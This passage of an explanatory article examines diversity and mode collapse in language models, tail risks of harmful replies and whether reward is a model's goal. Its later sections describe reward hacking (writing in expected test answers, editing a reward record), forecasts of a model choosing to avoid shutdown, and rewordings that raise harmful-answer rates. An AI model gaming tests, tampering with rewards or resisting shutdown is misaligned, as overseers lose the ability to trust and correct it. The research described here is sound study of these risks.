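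Their remedy splits the KL penalty into an entropy bonus with weight α and a penalty with weight β for text that is unlikely under the reference policy. This changes the best policy by raising the usual probability of each complete answer to the power β/α. Setting α to twice β makes the model try coordinates 12% of the time, so at least one of ten attempts uses them 71% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that models trained this way were more accurate on hard mathematics problems when allowed repeated attempts.

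Variety also matters during outcome-based reinforcement learning. *PRISM* (2026) points out that once a model's attempts are all variants of one solution, the model can learn little more from the reward.

### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, a practice known as silicon sampling. They describe a person in the prompt, have the model answer as that person, and add up the answers from many such personas.

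Jang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on 100 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with a five-point answer scale. They had GPT-4o answer every question as each of 100 personas defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The total variation distance between the personas' answers and the public's averaged 0.46. In a second test without personas, they asked GPT-4o to estimate in one reply what share of the public would give each answer, and the distance fell to 0.22.

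To see how much a single persona's answers varied, they ran 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each. In 57% of the combinations, all 50 answers were identical.

This is a problem because people who share those six attributes still disagree. Suppose a country has two groups of equal size, and 60% of one and 55% of the other support a new tax. A model that gives every persona its group's most common answer predicts 100% support, when the true figure is 57.5%. Yet it predicts 57.5% of individuals correctly, while a model that matches each group's split predicts only 51% correctly. Matching is therefore better than maximizing for predicting totals, although it is worse for predicting individuals.

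Personas copied from Pew's actual respondents did no better (0.48), so badly chosen personas don't explain the result. A lack of information about public opinion doesn't explain it either, because even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's direct estimates were worst, they were closer to the survey (0.34) than the personas' answers were (0.49).

Jang and colleagues conclude that the model can describe distributions it cannot sample from. They found an even larger gap on tasks whose prompts stated the odds, where descriptions missed the target by 0.03 and single draws by 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the prompt. But the model only had to repeat the odds to describe those distributions. The survey is a better test, although GPT-4o's training data may have included Pew's results. A distance of 0.22 is still large, and researchers can't check the estimates for a population that nobody has surveyed.

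### Writing and ideas

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 replies to each. They scored the similarity of two replies with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Unrelated replies score about 0.1, and identical ones score 1. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Pooling replies from several models may therefore add less variety than expected.

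Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible replies to the same request will score as similar on this scale. When they compared replies to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. The share Jiang and colleagues reported for all pairs under one sampling method, 61%, is still two to three times as high.

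The models do concentrate on certain ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 replies included a river. So did 90.2% of 2,150 replies from 43 of the original study's models. But replies about time were among the least varied for the 12 topics the researchers tried.

Neither study shows how many people would also choose a river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. If 80% would, the newer models are close to matching human writing, but if only 20% would, the models have narrowed its range. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

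Other studies find similar favourites. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), six models took a creativity test that asks for unrelated words. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output, and 19 words were among the top 30 for at least three models. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

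*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one stock story, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A model that repeats this story may be matching its training data, but those data are narrow.

### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature makes neglected good answers more likely, but it also makes nonsense more likely. Banayeeanzade and colleagues examined the next-token probabilities of 14 models and found that acceptable tokens were often scattered among unacceptable ones far down the ranking. Errors build up over a long reply. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being bad, a 100-token reply has a 90% chance of containing no bad tokens. At 1% per token, that chance falls to 37%. The stories that Slocum and colleagues generated at a temperature of 1.4 already contained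 many non-words.

Sampling programs often discard the least likely tokens before picking one, but it is hard to know where to set the cutoff. When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a US state, the valid tokens all ranked above the invalid ones. A cutoff in the right place gave full variety without errors, but the standard rules put the cutoff elsewhere. In story writing, good and bad tokens are so mixed in the ranking that any cutoff either loses good continuations or admits bad ones.

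Banayeeanzade and colleagues also used a judge model to mark acceptable tokens, and sampled only from those for the first two tokens of each reply. This raised the average variety score to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best standard cutoff and 0.25 with no cutoff, although results varied widely. The model evidently gave some probability to good alternatives, but ranking tokens by probability wasn't enough to identify them.

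Jiang and colleagues found that replies stayed similar even at a temperature of 2 with a cutoff rule called min-p, and concluded that changes to training are an important part of the solution. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p's own human evaluations show no gain in variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

### Varying the prompt

Jang and colleagues suggest that researchers who need an answer from each simulated person randomly vary the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This method needs no extra calls to the model, and it reduced the distance between the simulated answers and the survey results from 0.46 to 0.36. In a smaller test on 20 questions, it reduced the distance by 0.112, compared with only 0.015 for a temperature of 1.5. Changing just the spacing, punctuation and opening words had no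 effect.

Some of the added variation reflects real differences of opinion, because the gap between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to the gap between real Democrats and Republicans, with the correlation across questions rising from 0.57 to 0.68. The gain in spread alone could be noise, since almost any added spread would improve on answers that barely vary. The method can't produce an opinion that the model never gives, and nobody knows why reordering the options changes an otherwise fixed answer.

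For open-ended writing, Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the metaphor request in five ways, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the replies more varied on their numerical measures. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, so much of the added variety may be in the replies' wording.

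### Asking for several answers at once

Along with their account of typicality bias, Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, a prompting method that asks a model for several answers and a probability for each. For example, a user might ask for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. A model that always gives its most likely reply would tell the same joke every time it was asked for one, but its most likely list of five would contain five different jokes.

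Zhang and colleagues compared this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. Their automatic score runs from 0 to 100, and people rated pairs of replies from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, automatic score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
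| Jokes, automatic score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list produces nearly all of the gain in variety. Asking for probabilities as well adds more for poems and stories. Quality fell somewhat in the smaller models, and long lists also reduced it.

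*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many right answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain list covered 92.8% of the possibilities, and also asking for probabilities lowered coverage to 87.2%. With Llama 8B, it raised coverage slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%.

A varied list also doesn't guarantee that answers will vary between conversations. Zhang and colleagues pooled 30 replies per prompt, collected in six lists of five. If all six lists had contained the same five jokes, 83% of the pairs in the pool would still have been two different jokes, even though every user would have received the same list.

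Someone must also choose from the list, and a program that always takes the first item causes the collapse again. The program could instead draw an item using the stated probabilities and an external random number. Foster's models followed stated odds almost perfectly once they had such numbers. A number that the model makes up can't replace an external one. When Jang and colleagues guided GPT-4o through a sampling procedure step by step, it still missed the targets by 0.48 because its "random" number was skewed.

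External randomness works best when someone can list the options and knows how likely each should be. A writer could ask the model for 20 premises, then roll a die to pick one, but the stories would be only as varied as the premises.

Remedies in training include the reward-matching methods described earlier and the separate entropy bonus of Slocum and colleagues. Only a developer can apply them, but users then don't need special prompts.

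### When less variety is better

A patient who asks for the safe dose of a drug needs the model's best answer every time, because matching probabilities would make the model wrong more often.

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that the task determines which differences are useful. Replies to a factual question should agree, solutions to a mathematics problem can use different methods but should reach the same answer, and stories should differ in plot or setting. On questions with one right answer, high temperatures and general requests for diversity produced about two different answers across five replies, so at least one was wrong.

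Their alternative is to have the model classify the task first, then prompt for the kind of variety that suits it. With this approach, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave one consistent answer to factual questions. On mathematics problems, it produced two or three different methods in five replies. But the approach depends on classifying the task correctly, which commercial models did about 85% of the time and open models only about half the time.

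The same point applies to some reported evidence of collapse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a finding that after preference training, 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions got replies that all meant the same thing. These questions are factual, so giving the same answer every time is a fault only if the answer is wrong.

Bad answers can also raise measured variety. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) had models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. They counted a program only if it ran without errors on every test input, and treated two programs as the same if they gave the same outputs. By this measure, preference-trained models produced more variety than base models or models with supervised fine-tuning alone, even though their working programs included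 more duplicates.

For example, if 8 of a base model's 32 programs work and all 8 differ, the user gets 8 distinct working programs. If a trained model produces 28 working programs but half are duplicates, the user gets 14. The ranking could change with more attempts, since the base model might keep finding new programs after the trained one starts repeating itself. The trained model may therefore be better for a user who wants a few usable ideas, while the base model may be better for one who can run thousands of attempts and has a reliable checker.

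## Is a maximizing model easier to predict?

A model that always gives its most likely answer is easy to predict when it gets the same prompt again, but it can be harder to predict when the wording changes. Predictability can also do harm if an opponent profits from guessing the model's next move or if thousands of copies make the same mistake.

### Repeating an answer

If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, two replies to the same prompt agree 58% of the time. If training cubes the odds, the split becomes 93/7 and agreement rises to 86%. If the model always gives the likelier answer, its replies always agree.

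Suppose rewording the prompt moves the underlying probabilities of two answers from 52/48 to 48/52. A matcher then gives the first answer 4 percentage points less often, while a maximizer switches from always giving the first answer to always giving the second. If the rewording instead moves the probabilities from 80/20 to 70/30, the matcher shifts by 10 points and the maximizer doesn't change. Sharpening therefore makes a model less sensitive to rewording when one answer is much more likely, and more sensitive when two answers are nearly tied.

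In one game from Foster's experiments, with prizes between $100 and $400, Gemma 4 answered without reasoning. It chose one move every time the prompt listed that move first and never when the prompt listed it second. When Foster raised the largest prize for that move to $800, Gemma chose it in 92% of replies, and the order mattered much less.

However, a matcher's odds don't always change gradually. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models they were testing. The chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one extreme case, a question about spreading xenophobia, the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.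 But a tester who looked only at the most likely reply would probably have seen a refusal both times.

### Rare bad answers

A model that gives a bad answer 1% of the time has a 99.996% chance of giving at least one bad answer over 1,000 independent calls. Cubing the odds of a bad answer lowers the chance per call to about one in a million, and the chance of any bad answer over 1,000 calls to about 0.1%. Over a million calls, the chance is still 64%.

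Sharpening makes a bad answer more common when it is already the more likely one. Cubing the odds raises a bad answer's probability from 60% to 77%, and a model that always picks the likelier answer gives the bad one every time. That model's fault is at least easy to find, because testing the prompt once reveals it.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes post-training as pushing undesirable answers into the tail of the distribution, where they can still appear in large-scale use. To measure how much remains there, Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. They first took the most likely token at every step, then sampled 10,000 replies per request at a temperature of 1.

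| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, most likely tokens | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which replies were harmful, and with so many samples, even rare mistakes could inflate these figures. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once. Olmo's result suggests that this judge was more accurate than that. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the requests, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's replies.

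Always taking the most likely token doesn't remove rare failures, because an unusual prompt can still cause one. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues studied this case, where only the prompts are random, in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). They generated random strings of tokens as prompts and looked for extremely long or repetitive replies. After each round they kept the prompts with the most extreme replies and explored similar ones. For example, if they kept the top tenth of prompts in each of three rounds, and a fifth of the final prompts produced replies past the threshold, the estimated probability of such a reply would be 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

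They found such failures in all 12 models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 calls. The probabilities are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often users would see these failures, because real users don't type random tokens.

### Forecasting from small tests

Testers can estimate a rare reply's probability without waiting for it to appear in ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then corrected for the change. A reply that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model counts as one-thousandth of a reply. With 500 samples, this method can measure a probability of about one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights.

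It is harder to forecast how a model will respond to untested requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that each test request produces an unwanted behaviour. They then convert each p to −ln(−ln p), fit a line to the ten highest values, and extend the line to larger numbers of requests.

In an invented example, the worst request in 100 has a p of 0.034% and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1.8%, so −ln p halves from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase, the worst request in 10,000 will have a p of 14%, and the worst in 100,000 will have a p of 37%, although no test request came close to that.

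Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, mostly on Claude 3 and 3.5 models. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is useful for deciding where to look, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. The forecasts also depend on later users sending the same kinds of request as the testers, which someone trying to misuse the model may not do.

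The method depends on near misses, which don't show up in replies if a model always gives its most likely answer. Counting replies then yields a p of 0 or 1 for each request, which leaves no trend to extend. But the underlying probabilities may still show one. Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions under many system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) and forecast the highest probability it would give to a misaligned answer, such as one that avoided a shutdown. A model that always picks the likelier option switches to the misaligned answer when that answer's probability passes 50%. When no tested system prompt had raised the probability to 50%, the forecasts were off by an average of 14 percentage points.

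OpenAI forecasts more common misbehaviour by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. They compared how often the new model misbehaved in these replays with how often it did after release. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

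For GPT-5.4, though, replay was no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for a kind of misbehaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. The error was mostly because the replay didn't reproduce the real system closely enough. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to targeted tests, which are still necessary for behaviour too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary conversations.

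### Opponents who can guess the next move

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who always chooses heads loses every time to an opponent who has noticed the pattern, so each player should choose at random, with equal chances of heads and tails.

Foster gave models an uneven version of this game, which Goeree and Holt had used with people in 2001. The table shows the prizes in one version.

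| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects 20 − 10p dollars from Left and 10 + 10p from Right. These are equal at p = ½, so Row should play Top half the time to keep Column from exploiting Row's choices. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects 10 + 70q from Top and 20 − 10q from Bottom. These are equal at q = ⅛, so Column should play Left one-eighth of the time. Oddly, Row's $80 prize affects how often Column should play Left but not how often Row should play Top.

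With reasoning, all six models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies as Row, compared with 96% for the people in Goeree and Holt's experiment. A Column player who expects Top can play Right every time and earn $20, a third more than the $15 average when both players mix correctly. Row then gets $10 instead of an average of $18.75.

In the sample of replies Foster read, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always worked out the correct mix and then argued for a single move. In one reply, Gemma noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then added, "But since I have to pick one". This makes some sense, because both moves earn the same on average if the opponent is mixing correctly, and the prompt described a single game against a stranger. Picking a single move becomes a weakness when an opponent can learn from many such games.

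Foster then measured how much an opponent could gain by predicting the model's moves. For each version of the prompt, the opponent used half of the model's replies to choose its best move, then played that move against the other half. The table shows the opponent's gain over the equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all the prizes. It also shows how often two replies to the same prompt gave the same move when the model played Row with the largest prize multiplier, which would be 50% with correct mixing.

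| Model | Opponent's gain | Gain with random numbers available | Same move | Same move with random numbers available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | −2% | 90% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 4% | 95% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16% | 7% | 98% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24% | 11% | 99% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 22% | 4% | 99% | 61% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56% | 14% | 94% | 50% |

When the models could request random numbers, the opponent still gained about 4% to 14% against four of them. Its gains against Haiku and Luna were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gemma requested a random number in 98% of decisions when the prizes were symmetrical, but in only 7% when Row's top prize was larger. The same models had followed stated odds closely once they had random numbers, so much of the remaining problem is deciding to randomize and choosing the right probabilities.

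These gains assume an opponent who can collect replies to the exact prompt. Nemotron usually chose the first-listed move when playing as Column, but an outsider would need to know the order of the moves in its prompt to exploit that habit. When the right mix is known in advance, Foster suggests prescribing it and supplying the random numbers.

### Many copies of one model

An opponent who has learned one copy's habits can use them against every other copy in a similar situation. Even without an opponent, copies can cause trouble because they make the same mistakes.

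Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each have a 1% chance of making a certain mistake. If their mistakes are independent, about 10 copies will be wrong, and almost certainly not all of them. If the copies always give the same answer, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 are wrong together. The expected number of mistakes is 10 in both cases, but an organization may be able to cope with 10 failures and not with 1,000.

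Copies of a model that match probabilities disagree more than copies that maximize, but their answers aren't independent judgements, because all the copies share the same probabilities. A vote among many copies only recovers the model's most probable answer, so it can't correct the model on questions where that answer is wrong.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse even when it is more accurate for any one user. For example, two firms in turn each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is strong. A shared algorithm ranks the strong applicant first 60% of the time and second 15% of the time. Each firm's own recruiter is less accurate, ranking the strong applicant first 50% of the time and second or third 25% of the time each. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires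 the strong applicant 75% of the time. If they use their own recruiters, whose errors are independent, this rises to 81%, because the second recruiter often picks the strong applicant when the first did not.

Agreement between models doesn't by itself show that they share a fault. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that some questions are harder than others. If all questions were equally hard, two unrelated models that are each right 70% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of them. If half the questions are easy (90% right) and half are hard (50%), that rises to 66%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. With four options and random errors, this would happen a third of the time. A higher rate could still come from one especially tempting wrong option.

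### Human data or rewards?

Someone who can't test a model in a new situation could predict its behaviour from what people in its training data would do, or from what later training rewarded. In Foster's game, people's behaviour is an excellent forecast for Row, but the match could come from imitation, calculation or recall. If Row assumes that Column is equally likely to play Left or Right, Top earns $45 on average and Bottom earns $15. Most of the sampled Qwen replies for Row used this calculation, and two of the Gemini replies named Goeree and Holt's paper.

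Predictions based on human behavior are less accurate when the models are told the odds. People tend to match probabilities in guessing games, whereas these models nearly always gave the more likely letter.

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that imitation and reward-like training can lead to similar play, so it can be hard to tell from a model's behaviour which kind of training produced it. Regret here is how much more a player loses than it would have lost by making the best single choice throughout. Park and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a model trained to predict somewhat noisy human decisions behaves like a known algorithm that adds random noise to each option's record and picks the best. The model's average regret per round then shrinks toward zero. They also proposed training a model directly to reduce regret, and showed that in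 a simple network this can produce a closely related algorithm. GPT-4 kept its regret low in many of their games, but failed in some simple ones.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests a way to combine the two forecasts, which is to multiply the starting model's odds by e^(reward gap/β). Suppose the starting model gives the usual human answer 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time, and β is 0.1.

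| Extra reward for the other answer | Best policy's probability of giving it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 1 | 99.96% |

Rewards are better for predicting what a trained model will answer when one answer earns much more than the others, as with checked answers in mathematics. When the answers earn the same, it is better to predict from the starting model, although training can drift toward one answer for no reason that either forecast captures. A forecast from rewards has to use the rewards that training actually gave, including any it gave by mistake.

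### Is reward the model's goal?

Predicting a model's behavior from its rewards doesn't require the model to pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward changes a model by making certain actions more likely in certain situations. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognize trash and pick it up. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, it may have no reason to press the button, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead of clearing trash.

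In reply to the objection that training selects for models that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is always the only red one, a robot that seeks red objects does as well in training as one that seeks reward. Turner calls a model a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

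*Two notions of a goal*, a forum post from December 2025, makes a related distinction between optimization during training and the way a finished model chooses its actions. If training stops at release, only the second continues. People keep learning as they act, so in them both happen at once.

Critics answer that language models do optimize reward, citing reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers intended. But reward hacking covers more than one kind of behaviour. The table shows how a model rewarded in training for code that passes tests would behave under each of three possible goals.

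| Situation | Wants correct code | Wants to pass the tests | Wants a high recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests are thorough | Writes correct code | Writes correct code | Writes correct code |
| The tests check only a few known inputs | Writes correct code | May write in the expected answers | May write in the expected answers |
| The model can edit the reward record | Writes correct code | Passes the tests | Edits the record |

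If a model writes in the expected answers, that counts against the first goal but doesn't separate the other two. Turner made this point in 2025 and cited an experiment in which Anthropic gradually trained a model on tasks it could game, then let it edit its own reward function. The model edited it in well under 1% of trials. This is evidence against a strong drive to raise the recorded reward in that model, but weaker evidence about reward-seeking in general, because a model could choose actions for their expected reward without tampering. Nobody has a reliable test for that motive, and the word "reward" in a model's reasoning may just refer to doing well.

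Turner's original argument, which covered policy-gradient methods such as PPO, also didn't analyse what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has learned about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, from its pretraining text, so further training could strengthen reward-seeking reasoning that is already present. Turner now accepts this and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

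Concentrated choices are weak evidence about whether a model's goal is reward. Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's answers constant but leaves its weights unchanged, so it can't give the model a new goal. GPT-4o's habit of answering 42 is as concentrated as a correct answer to a sum. A model whose goal is reward might also vary its choices, for example when guarding servers against an attacker who learns its habits. To tell whether the goal is the reward or the task, an experimenter has to test the model where the two favor different choices.
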